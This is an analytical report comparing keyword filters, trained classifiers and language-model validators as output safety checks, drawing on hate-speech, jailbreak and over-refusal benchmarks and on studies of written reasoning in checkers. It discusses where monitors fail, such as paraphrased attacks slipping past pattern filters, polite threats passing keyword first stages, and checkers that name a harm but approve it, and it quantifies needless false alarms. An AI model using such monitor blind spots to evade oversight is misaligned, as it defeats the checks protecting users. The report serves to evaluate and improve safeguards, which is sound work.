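| Texts | SiftNinja | Perspective | Tweet classifier |
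|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful: open expressions of hatred | 7.9% | 98.6% | 88.6% |
| Hateful: slurs | 50.0% | 66.0% | 60.4% |
| Hateful: implicit | 0.0% | 85.0% | 71.4% |
| Harmless: statements that nobody in a group deserves to die, and the like | 96.2% | 3.8% | 12.8% |
| Harmless: quotations of hate that condemn it | 79.8% | 15.6% | 26.6% |
| Harmless: reclaimed slurs | 18.5% | 28.4% | 39.5% |

SiftNinja's results resemble those of a short word list. It caught half of the slurs, very little else, and none of the implicit hate. But the two trained classifiers caught most of the implicit hate, so detecting harm that lacks tell-tale words does not always require a checker that reasons.

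Classifiers do worse on implicit hate than on explicit hate. *Lost in Moderation*, a 2025 audit, tested five commercial moderation services on 7,800 statements from ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection of implicit hate. It found that Amazon's service missed 52% of the hateful statements, Microsoft's 64% and Perspective 75%. Google's missed only 36%, but it also flagged 39% of the harmless ones. The audit lists a 33% miss rate for OpenAI's service, but the accuracy in the same table implies about 54%, given that half of the statements were hateful. On a collection of longer comments with explicit hate, the five services missed between 2% and 28% of the hateful comments.

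Some of these misses came from a very cautious threshold, at which Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of ToxiGen's harmless statements. Perspective scores a randomly chosen hateful statement higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 83% of the time, so a lower threshold would have caught many more hateful statements but also raised more false alarms.

Researchers assembled these collections to be difficult, so they show that such harm exists but not how common it is. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* gives a figure for ordinary writing. The researchers adapted existing word lists to the way teenagers write, and trained raters labelled 171,468 entries that 22 teenagers had typed on their phones. The adapted list missed about 14% of the 749 suicide-related entries. Tell-tale words are therefore common in these entries, but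 they are probably much rarer in dangerous advice, such as the reply that told a patient to stop taking a medicine.

### What language models recognise

Wang and Song (2026) ran HateCheck in September 2026 on four recent language models for *Same Sentence, Different Construct*: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. The models' balanced accuracy was between 95.3% and 96.6%, compared with 69% calculated from Perspective's 2020 results.

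Most of that improvement comes from fewer false alarms. Perspective caught 89.5% of the hateful texts, but it also flagged 51.8% of the harmless ones. A model with a balanced accuracy of 95.3% flagged at most 9.4% of the harmless texts, even if it caught every hateful one. The newer models may also have been trained on HateCheck texts, which have been public for years.

Hy4 missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than identically worded sentences about the other six groups. For example, it classified a sentence about feeling disdain for "these trans people" as hate speech, but the same sentence about "these women" as personal dislike. Wang and Song then added HateCheck's own definition of hate speech to the prompt. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, but the gap only narrowed to 6.7 points, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Hy4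 also began to miss 13 hateful statements about immigrants that it had caught before, citing their absence from the definition. A model given a written policy can therefore treat omissions as literally as a rule-based filter does, and still fail to protect groups the policy covers.

Older and smaller models did much worse. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports that a Mistral model missed 42% of HateCheck's implicit hate, and that a Llama 3 model flagged 94% of the harmless texts that quote hate to condemn it. Performance also depends on language. In the Tamil part of *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a version of the test for Southeast Asian languages, a Gemini model caught 93% of the implicit hate, while a DeepSeek model caught 29%.

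Language models also rely partly on tell-tale words, as keyword filters do, but cost more to run. *SuiChat-CN* (2026) tested how well more than 40 models assessed suicide risk in Chinese group chats. Many of the models caught fewer people at risk when the words related to suicide were masked. Removing the rest of the conversation worsened most models' results even more, which supports giving validators context.

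### Simple filters and language models on the same texts

The most direct evidence comes from tests in which both kinds of checker judge the same items. *JailbreakBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks on chatbots, compared five language models with a string-matching judge to find an automatic way to decide whether a chatbot had given in to a harmful request. Three experts labeled 200 answers to jailbreak prompts, and the test set also included 100 harmless examples. The string-matching judge looks for stock phrases of refusal, such as "I'm sorry", and counts any answer without one as harmful.

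*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) repeats the comparison between GPT-4 and a keyword judge on 100 answers. The study of teenagers' phones compares its word list with GPT-4o mini, a small language model.

| Test | Items | Simple filter: recall | Simple filter: false positives | Language model: recall | Language model: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
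| *JailbreakBench* | 300 chatbot answers, 110 harmful | 90.9% | 64.2% | 90.9% | 10.0% |
| *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* | 100 chatbot answers, 38 harmful | 86.8% | 53.2% | 86.8% | 4.8% |
| Teenagers' phones | 171,468 entries, 749 suicide-related | 86% | about 0.3% | 86% | about 0.7% |

The numbers of harmful answers, and the false-positive rates in the last row, follow from the published rates.

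The two checkers have the same recall in every row, so none of these tests shows a language model catching more harm in total, although the two may have caught different items. They differ in how many false alarms they raise.

In the two tests on chatbot answers, that difference strongly favours the language model. The string matcher in *JailbreakBench* doesn't score answers, so to bring its false-positive rate down to GPT-4's 10%, an operator would have to release about 84% of the answers it flagged, chosen at random. Its recall would then fall to about 14%, compared with 91% for GPT-4.

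But the string matcher is a weak baseline, because it flags any helpful answer to an innocent question and no operator would use it to protect users. Trained classifiers are a better comparison. In the same test, Llama Guard 2 was almost as good as GPT-4, catching 89.1% of the harmful answers with a false-positive rate of 13.2%. The original Llama Guard caught only 39.1%, with a false-positive rate of 9.0%.

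Refusals also made the test easy, because even a weak judge can tell that "I can't help with that" is harmless. An output check would have to prove useful on answers that aren't refusals, and *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) includes a set of only those. On this set, 64.7% of the answers that *JailbreakBench*'s judge flagged were harmful, and its F1 of 69.6 implies that it caught about 75% of the harmful answers.

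On the teenagers' phones, the word list did better than GPT-4o mini. Both found about 640 of the suicide-related entries, but GPT-4o mini raised roughly 1,130 false alarms and the list roughly 490. The list's makers had fitted it to one harm and one age group, which nobody can do for every harm a general assistant might cause. GPT-4o mini is also a weak model by current standards.

The clearest case of a language model finding harm that another checker missed is in *Beyond Simulations*, where a language-model judge reviewed 20,000 real sessions with Ash, a mental-health chatbot that already had a safety classifier. The judge flagged 224 of the 10,000 sessions from December 2025 for possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The classifier had caught 156 of these. Clinicians read the other 68 and confirmed the risk in 35, or about half. For suicide risk, most operators would probably accept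 one false alarm for each extra catch.

However, clinicians did not read the sessions the judge passed, so nobody counted the cases it missed. The classifier had overlooked the risk in all 35 confirmed cases, but Ash had already referred each user to a crisis line, so the judge found no failures by the chatbot in that group. Across all 20,000 sessions, clinicians confirmed risk in 80 sessions that the classifier had missed, and Ash had given no crisis information in three of them.

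Results for agents' actions are similar to those for chatbot answers. In *StepShield*, the language-model judge had somewhat higher recall than the pattern-based guard, but its main advantage was again fewer false alarms. Other studies test only one of the two methods. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) reports 68.8% recall and 73.3% precision for a pattern-based guardrail on deliberately difficult cases, but no language model judged the same cases.

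### False alarms on alarming words

The usual test for needless caution is XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts that sound alarming and, for contrast, 200 harmful ones. A filter with "kill" on its list would wrongly flag the test's question about killing a Python process.

XSTest was written for models that answer prompts, so using it to test an output check requires adding answers. *JailbreakBench* includes 100 harmless examples that pair XSTest prompts with responses. One of the judges, a Llama 2 model trained for HarmBench to recognise harmful answers, flagged many of these examples, which raised its overall false-positive rate to 26.8%. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 19 of all 190 harmless items, so it flagged at most 19 of these 100.

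Recent classifiers do much better on XSTest. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, Llama Guard 3, which gives no reasons, raised wrongful refusals on the test by only 0.3 points. A validator that reasons could hardly improve on that, so a good XSTest score is now weak evidence that reasoning reduces false alarms.

Quotations and reclaimed slurs remain harder for validators to judge. In Wang and Song's tests, MiniMax flagged 27 of the 173 texts that quote hate to condemn it. It objected to the quoted words even though its explanations identified them as quotations. Of GLM's 13 false alarms on texts about Black people, eight involved reclaimed slurs. Such errors affect the people the filter is supposed to protect.

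### AVI and SAFESHIELD

Two systems combine simple filters with language models, and their overall results may look like evidence for validators. *Innovative Guardrails for Generative AI* (Shvetsova, Katalshov and Lee, 2025) presents one of them, AVI, a gateway between an application and its language model. AVI checks prompts and outputs with keywords, text patterns, classifiers and similarity measures, and can add trusted documents to the model's context. The paper reports that AVI reduced successful attacks by 82% and toxic content by 75%.

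The 82% figure applies to prompts. AVI let through about 14% of 95 attacks, compared with 78% for the model alone. However, Shvetsova and colleagues estimated the 78% from other benchmark reports rather than measuring it.

The 75% reduction does concern outputs. On 150 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, AVI lowered the average toxicity of a model's answers from 0.72 to 0.18. It blocked or changed about 65% of the answers. If it had picked 65% at random and replaced them with text that scored zero, the average would have fallen to 0.25. Most of the reduction could therefore come from how often AVI intervened, and the test included no set of harmless answers to show how often it intervened wrongly. Perspective supplied the toxicity scores, so a polite threat that Perspective missed would not have counted as toxic.

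The abstract of the published version, *Innovative Guardrails for Generative AI* (2025), credits a "contextual reasoning module" with making answers more neutral and accurate. The module retrieves documents, and the team assessed it by reading examples. In the three published examples, including a request to promote anorexia, the model refused with or without the module. The documents made the refusals more informative, but the module caught no additional harm. The prototype checked for false statements with a keyword match, looking for "Paris" in an answer about the capital of France. The experiments don't isolate an effect of reasoning. GitHub user ADanMan has since published the code for a 2026 successor in *AVI*, so other researchers could try to measure such an effect.

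SAFESHIELD (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) can be examined more closely because the researchers removed parts of it and measured the result. Its input check combines a list of harmless patterns, rules against harmful ones and a trained classifier. Its output check screens the answer for explicitly or implicitly harmful material and tests whether it is consistent and faithful to its sources. The researchers first compared SAFESHIELD with Qwen3-4B, the small model it protects, and with Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails, on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts.

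| System | Harmful prompts stopped | Harmless prompts stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B alone | 69.0% | 1.5% |
| NeMo Guardrails | 52.0% | 0.0% |
| SAFESHIELD | 88.0% | 10.5% |

SAFESHIELD stopped 19 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than the model alone did, but it also stopped seven times as many harmless prompts, so part of the gain may come from a stricter setting.

Of 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, 16.5% succeeded with neither check, 6.75% with only the output check, and 0.25% with only the input check. The rules and classifier at the input had already stopped nearly everything, and adding the output check left the rate at 0.25%. This may be due more to HarmBench, whose requests are mostly harmful on their face, than to the limits of output checks in general. Alone, the output check stopped more than half of the requests that would otherwise have succeeded. But Zhou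 and colleagues removed its parts together, so the reduction could have come from the plain screening of the answer as easily as from the search for unstated harm.

### Where simple filters do better

Simple filters have an advantage when the harm lies in a string with a fixed format, such as a payment card number, because a program can recognise it without assessing intent. AVI's detector for personal data, tested on 70 invented sentences, reached an F1 of about 98 for card numbers but 92 for names, which have no fixed format.

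In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026), a text-pattern filter blocked so many known attack prompts that the safety training of the Gemini model behind it added no measurable protection. Paraphrasing the attacks lowered the filter's block rate by 15 percentage points for one kind of attack and 25 for another. This filter screened prompts, but an output filter that looks for fixed wording would have the same weakness.

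Slurs in less common languages are a more surprising case. On the Tamil slurs in *SEAHateCheck*, OpenAI's o3 was right 25% of the time and a DeepSeek model was never right. The scores are all multiples of one-eighth, which suggests that there were only eight texts. But a Tamil speaker could list those slurs in an afternoon, and a filter using that list would have caught all eight.

### Safety judgements and ethical judgements

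None of these comparisons tests a validator built to apply an ethical standard. The closest is the GPT-4 judge in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, which is prompted to decide whether an answer "violates ethical, legal, or safety guidelines". But its prompt also lists the answer's clarity, detail and accuracy as things to consider. These criteria measure how useful the answer would be to an attacker, and a vague but cruel letter to a tenant would score low on all of them.

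SAFESHIELD's results suggest that ethical judgement is harder than catching invented facts or harmful requests. On its creators' own test of 600 cases, the system correctly handled 97% of those about invented facts and 81% of the harmful or hostile requests, but only 70% of the 120 about the safety of outputs. Zhou and colleagues explain that these 120 often call for "normative interpretation", and list pseudoscientific framing and comparisons between protected groups among the failures. No simpler filter was tested separately on the same 120 cases, so 70% might still be better than such a filter would score.

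The way researchers build test sets adds to the problem. Röttger and colleagues left jokes out of *HateCheck* because their interviewees disagreed about which ones were hateful, and one called it a matter of value judgement. This was sensible because a test needs reliable labels, but it removes many of the cases where weighing context and consequences would matter most and leaves those a good classifier is most likely to get right.

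## What written reasoning adds and what it costs

When a language model outperforms a simpler filter, its written reasoning may not be the reason. The model may recognise the threat to the tenant as soon as it reads the letter, and the reasoning it then writes may not change the verdict. This matters to an operator because a model can read a letter in one step but has to write its reasoning one token at a time, which makes each check slower. The best test is to compare the same model with and without written reasoning and change nothing else.

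### Removing only the reasoning

Several studies start from GuardReasoner, a checker from 2025 that writes an explanation before its verdict. Its developers trained it on about 127,000 examples, each with an explanation and a verdict, then trained it further on hard cases. It scored better than many earlier checkers, but it also differed from them in its base model and training data, so its higher scores did not show that reasoning helped.

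*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) separated these factors by training two versions of a small Llama model on GuardReasoner's examples, one to write the explanation and then the verdict, and the other to write only the verdict. Na did the same with T5, an older model, and also trained ModernBERT, which reads a whole text at once and labels it without writing anything. The table gives F1 averaged over three tasks: recognising harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals.

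| Base model | Parameters | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT-large | 395 million | – | 82.90 |

For the Llama model, the difference is well within the variation between training runs. T5 did much worse with reasoning, but Na gives that result less weight, suspecting a weakness in how T5 generates text. GuardReasoner's one-billion-parameter version, which had extra training, scored 82.05, only 0.63 points more than the Llama model that gave no reasons. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports a similar result for checkers that examine images as well as text. On a standard test of responses, a checker that gave only verdicts matched one that reasoned.

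To find out why the reasoning made no difference, Na had the model regenerate it several times for each input. The majority verdict changed on only 5.08% of inputs, and Na concludes that the model mostly decides first and justifies the decision afterwards. But a model that reasoned well and consistently would also rarely change its verdict. In a more direct test, Na used a simple classifier to estimate, from the model's activations, the probability that a text was harmful. The estimate was about 0.67 both early in the reasoning and at the verdict.

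Na estimates that the ModernBERT classifier, called LeanGuard, needs about a hundredth of the computation of the reasoning model. The estimate assumes that the reasoning model processes the whole input again for every token of reasoning. Servers can store the results of processing the input and reuse them, so LeanGuard probably saves less computation than estimated. The delay from reasoning is harder to avoid, because the model must write its tokens one at a time.

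At a false-positive rate of 1%, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful texts, while the reasoning model caught only 10.1%. The two differ in design, size and earlier training, so we can't attribute the gap to reasoning alone.

### Why reasoning can lower recall

In *Reasoning's Razor*, a team at Apple (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on GuardReasoner's examples and tested it with reasoning on and off. At a 1% false-positive rate, recall was 40.0% without reasoning and 13.8% with it. Reasoning raised overall accuracy from about 77% to 80.6%, so an operator who looked only at accuracy would have picked the version that caught far less harm at that false-positive rate.

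The checker's score is the probability that the model assigns to the word "unsafe" when it reaches its verdict. A doubtful text may score 0.4 or 0.6 without reasoning. When the model first writes several sentences in favour of one answer, the verdict has to fit them, so the score moves close to 0 or 1. In one example, the score for a harmless prompt rose from 0.09 to 0.99.

At its default threshold, the reasoning model flagged 15.3% of harmless texts. Raising the threshold enough to cut that rate to 1% also removes most of the correct flags, because many of the wrongly flagged texts score as high as the harmful ones. Recall falls from 76.9% to 13.8%.

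Chegini and colleagues also show that average confidence rose steadily during the reasoning in cases that ended as false alarms. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a text counts as a false alarm only if its final score is high. However, the scores of texts in general also clustered at the extremes, which is enough to explain the loss of recall.

Asking the model to state its confidence doesn't solve the problem. When QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, rated its confidence from 0 to 100, recall at the 1% rate was 15.5% with reasoning and 10.0% without. Using the probability of the verdict word instead gave 16.8% with reasoning and 30.6% without. The "medium" that the property company's checker writes beside its verdict would therefore be a poor basis for a strict threshold.

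As a remedy, Chegini and colleagues favour running the model with and without written reasoning and averaging the two scores. The table shows results for five models not specially trained as checkers, with recall measured at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Model | Accuracy: reasoning | Accuracy: none | Accuracy: average of both | Recall: reasoning | Recall: none | Recall: average of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
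| Llama-3 1B | 65.8% | 54.5% | 67.2% | 3.5% | 21.7% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3 8B | 77.7% | 80.0% | 79.0% | 29.5% | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9% | 78.6% | 79.2% | 21.7% | 33.5% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.9% | 79.4% | 81.8% | 30.4% | 32.6% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.8% | 80.5% | 82.2% | 24.1% | 36.1% | 33.0% |

Averaging restored most of the recall lost to reasoning and usually kept the better accuracy. But it added almost no recall beyond what the models achieved without reasoning, and the operator still has to pay for the reasoning.

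Averaging the scores produced with and without reasoning worked better on a different task, checking whether an answer agrees with the supplied documents. On questions about Covid-19, QwQ-32B caught 26.6% of unsupported answers without reasoning, 70.6% with it and 79.2% with the averaged score, all at a 1% false-positive rate. Reasoning helped on this task because it already produced few false alarms. Comparing an answer with a document also takes several steps, whereas many harmful texts can be recognised immediately.

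### Easy and hard policies

Some moderation tasks also take several steps. *ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker from the bank Capital One that receives a user's prompt with a list of written policies and gives a verdict on each policy. The checker can reason about all the policies, none, or only those it judges difficult.

To identify hard cases independently, the team had three language models judge each pairing of a prompt and a policy 32 times. A pairing counted as hard if any model's most common verdict came up less than 85% of the time. On hard pairings, reasoning raised F1 by seven to nine points for a version built on Google's Gemma4-E4B, measured before its final stage of training. For a trained version built on Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-4B, it raised F1 from 21.8 to 44.9, which is still poor. Reasoning made almost no difference on easy pairings.

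Reasoning also introduced errors. During training, Kazemi Rad and colleagues compared each reasoned verdict with one that the same model gave without reasoning. By the end, out of every 100 verdicts that the Gemma version reasoned about, reasoning corrected about 23 and made 17 wrong. For the Nemotron version, it corrected 20 and made 18 wrong. The Gemma version was reasoning about roughly half the policies by then, so its net gain was about three in every 100 verdicts overall. Some changes in both directions may be due to chance, since a model's verdict on a hard policy can vary between runs even without reasoning.

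The next table compares the Gemma version of AdaGuard with OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. The first column of scores is for policies AdaGuard was not trained on, and the second is an average that includes five public safety tests.

| Checker and setting | F1, new policies | F1, all tests | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard, no reasoning | 86.6 | 89.3 | 2.64 |
| AdaGuard, always reasons | 88.2 | 89.7 | 11.55 |
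| AdaGuard, chooses when to reason | 88.2 | 90.3 | 7.45 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low effort | 86.7 | 90.5 | 8.12 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, medium effort | 86.6 | 90.0 | 22.12 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high effort | 77.7 | 82.0 | 62.97 |

Letting AdaGuard choose when to reason reduced the time taken by about a third without lowering accuracy. At high reasoning effort, gpt-oss-safeguard took nearly eight times as long as at low effort and scored 8.5 points lower overall, so the slowest setting is not necessarily the safest.

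The evidence for reasoning on hard policies has important limits. AdaGuard checks only prompts, so its results may not carry over to outputs. Language models wrote the policies, and the test policies came from the same process as the training ones. A larger Gemma model produced the reference verdicts after writing out its reasoning about each policy. A checker that reasons in a similar way may agree with those verdicts partly because it makes the same mistakes. One person reviewed 82 of the larger model's explanations and agreed with the automatic evaluator 93% of the time on whether the verdict was correct. This agreement is reassuring for typical cases, but errors are most likely in hard ones.

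### When reasoning should help

Na explains most of these results by arguing that, on the standard tests, harmful and harmless texts are already easy to tell apart from the model's first reading, so reasoning can add little. A single number computed from LeanGuard's activations ranked a harmful text above a harmless one 92.6% of the time. Na expects reasoning to help where a decision takes several steps, for instance because a policy combines several rules or the checker has to look something up.

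AdaGuard's hard policies seem to fit this description, since Kazemi Rad and colleagues wrote many policies with conditions and exceptions. The fit is imperfect because they defined a hard case by the models' inconsistency, not by the number of steps it required. A vague policy could also produce that inconsistency, and more reasoning would not make the policy clearer.

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) support Na's account more directly in *LPG*. They tested checkers on DynaBench, a benchmark whose items come with about 14 rules on average. Before testing, they shuffled the rules and, in some items, removed the one the text broke. A model they trained to give verdicts without reasoning was right 68.1% of the time, and written reasoning raised this to 73.1%.

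Another experiment tested whether checkers use the rules they are given. The researchers deleted only the rule that a harmful text broke, so the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B changed its verdict in 64% of cases without reasoning and 82% with it. DynaGuard-8B, a checker designed to read policies, did so in only 36%, so it was apparently judging most texts by what it had learned in training. Reasoning may therefore matter most when an operator's policy differs from what the model learned in training, as it might for a company with unusual rules about letters to tenants.

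Written reasoning alone doesn't guarantee that a model will apply unfamiliar rules well. GuardReasoner was trained to explain its verdicts under a fixed set of harm categories, and the explanations did not help it much with rules it had never seen. On the two sets of policy tests that Li and colleagues used, its eight-billion-parameter version was right only 60.4% of the time on average and took about four seconds per item.

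The letter about the contractor who will "deal with" the tenant's belongings is probably one of the hard cases, because judging it depends on how several rules interact. A checker could immediately judge a letter that says "pay or we will break your legs".

The studies that found gains from reasoning on complicated policies report accuracy or F1, but Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning can raise accuracy while lowering recall at a strict false-positive rate. Reasoning might therefore improve a checker's default verdicts on the property company's policy and still leave it with too many confident false alarms. Measuring recall at a 1% false-positive rate on hard policies would show whether it does. The models in these comparisons were also small by late 2026 standards, mostly between one and 32 billion parameters, and larger ones may use their reasoning better.

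### When the reason and the verdict disagree

An operator might accept the cost of reasoning even if it doesn't improve accuracy, because people can read the reasons. But the reasons must match the verdicts. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsisGuard*, found two kinds of mismatch in checkers trained to reason. In under-enforcement, the reasoning identifies a harm but the verdict is "safe". For example, a checker could explain that the contractor's visit is an implied threat and then approve the letter. In over-enforcement, the reasoning finds nothing wrong but the verdict is "unsafe".

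Texts with less consistent explanations also had less accurate verdicts. A confusing text could cause both, so the inconsistency may not have caused the errors. Wang and colleagues reduced the mismatches in two ways. They trained their checker, ConsisGuard, only on explanations that applied the policy correctly and led to the verdict. They also adjusted the parts of the model that produce the explanation and the verdict so that those parts worked together more closely. ConsisGuard's seven-billion-parameter version averaged an F1 of 81.6 on prompts, slightly above the 80.8 of GuardReasoner's largest version.

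A checker whose explanations match its verdicts more closely can still be less accurate. When Wang and colleagues trained a checker with a common method based on preferences between pairs of answers, its explanations matched its verdicts even better than ConsisGuard's did, but its F1 score was about a point lower. Language models scored this consistency, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that more checking by people would strengthen the scoring.

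Mismatches between an explanation and its verdict are useful in an audit because they are easy to find. The property company could have a second model compare the two and send any conflict to a person. The company should wait for that review before acting on the verdict, because either part may be wrong. An auditor needs to check both parts to find under-enforcement, where the checker recognises a harm in its explanation but allows the output anyway.

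An explanation that matches the verdict proves less than one that contradicts it. If Na is right that the model usually decides first, even a sound explanation may have had no influence on the verdict. Training may encourage this. To create examples for ConsisGuard, Wang and colleagues gave a teacher model the correct verdict and had it write an explanation to fit, and Li and colleagues did much the same. Checkers that learn from such examples practice justifying verdicts that someone else has already chosen.

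An auditor can test whether a checker's stated reason affects its verdict by deleting the rule it cites and running the same letter again. If the checker blocks a letter under the rule on threats, and still blocks it without that rule, something else produced the verdict. The test takes one more run per letter and doesn't rely on the checker's written explanation being accurate.

### Reasoning without writing it down

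Li and colleagues designed their own checker, Latent Policy Guardrail, to keep the benefit of reasoning with less computation. A model normally turns its activations into a word, then reads that word before producing the next one. Latent Policy Guardrail skips the words and feeds the activations back in directly. It takes four of these steps to work out the user's intention and six to find the relevant rules, then writes a short verdict, such as "unsafe, policy 3".

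The checker learns from a teacher model that reasons in writing. Part of the training brings the checker's activations at the moment of the verdict close to the teacher's. Without that part, its accuracy on one test dropped by nearly 20 points.

On DynaBench, the ten hidden steps gave 72.2% accuracy, keeping about four of the five points that written reasoning had added, in roughly a fifth of the time. Across both sets of policy tests, the checker averaged 0.75 seconds per item, compared with 8.4 seconds for a Qwen model of the same size that reasoned in writing. The checker's lead in accuracy over other fast checkers is less certain. It scored 96.9% on the test set that most resembled its training data, but on DynaBench it was less than half a point ahead of DynaGuard-8B. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar approach in CoLaGuard, which first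 learns to write explanations and then gradually replaces them with hidden steps.

The checker is faster because it doesn't write out its reasoning, so the tenant's landlord would learn which rule the letter had broken but not why. During training, Li and colleagues used an extra component to turn the hidden steps back into a short summary, then discarded the component. An operator who kept it might be able to recover a rough explanation when somebody appealed, though that explanation would need the same scepticism as a written one.

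### Two-stage checks

A two-stage check like OpenAI's on GPT-6 Astra also saves time, because the validator reasons only about the outputs that a fast first stage selects.

Suppose a system produces 1,000,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are harmful. A trained classifier with 98% recall and a 5% false-positive rate sends the validator 980 harmful outputs and 49,950 harmless ones, 50,930 in all. The validator catches 95% of the harmful outputs it receives and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones.

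| | Validator alone | Classifier, then validator |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs the validator reads | 1,000,000 | 50,930 |
| Harmful outputs caught | 950 | 931 |
| Harmless outputs blocked | 19,980 | 999 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 4.5% | 48% |

The two-stage check misses 19 more harmful outputs, but it blocks about a twentieth as many harmless ones. On a machine that handles one output at a time, the work would take about a week instead of 134 days if each check took 11.55 seconds, as AdaGuard's did when it always reasoned. Most users would notice no delay.

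The real gain would probably be smaller. A classifier has already flagged the harmless outputs that reach the validator, so they are likely to be harder to judge than average. If the validator wrongly flagged 10% of them instead of 2%, it would block 4,995 harmless outputs, and only 16% of its flags would be correct.

This arrangement also eases the problem that Chegini and colleagues found. The validator can wrongly flag up to 20% of the harmless outputs that reach it (9,990 out of 49,950) while the whole system's false-positive rate stays at 1%. In their tests, at a false-positive rate of 15%, reasoning did not raise recall for the four larger models in the table, but it lowered it by at most 1.3 points. An operator who wants written explanations would therefore lose very little recall.

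The weakness of a two-stage check is that the validator never sees what the first stage passes. Total recall is

total recall = first-stage recall × validator's recall on the outputs it receives

or 0.98 × 0.95 = 93.1% in the example. Even a perfect validator could not raise it above 98%.

That ceiling is high enough for many purposes, but it depends entirely on the first stage. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 harmful outputs contain a word on a keyword filter's list, and the other 400, like the polite threat to the tenant, contain none. The table shows how many from each group would reach the validator.

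| First stage | With a listed word (600) | Without one (400) | Highest possible recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 594 | 386 | 98% |
| Keyword filter | 570 | 20 | 59% |

The keyword filter sends the validator 95% of the harms with a listed word, but only the 5% of polite threats that happen to contain a listed word in an innocent sense. It releases the other 380 of the 400 polite threats, which the validator is there to catch. After such a filter, the validator can only remove false alarms. Testing the validator alone would not reveal the problem, because its recall on the outputs it received could still be excellent.

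When AdaGuard chooses whether to reason, it avoids this fixed ceiling because it still gives a verdict on the policies it classes as easy. But it could make a related mistake by treating a courteous letter as an easy case and giving its verdict without the reasoning that might have exposed the threat.

An operator can estimate what the first stage misses by sending the validator a random sample of the outputs that stage passed. With the keyword filter, a 1% sample would contain about 9,500 outputs, only about four of them harmful. A validator that wrongly flagged 2% of the rest would raise about 190 false alarms. Where practical, it is better to choose outputs by their possible effects than by their wording. The property company probably sends few enough letters about arrears that the validator could read every one.
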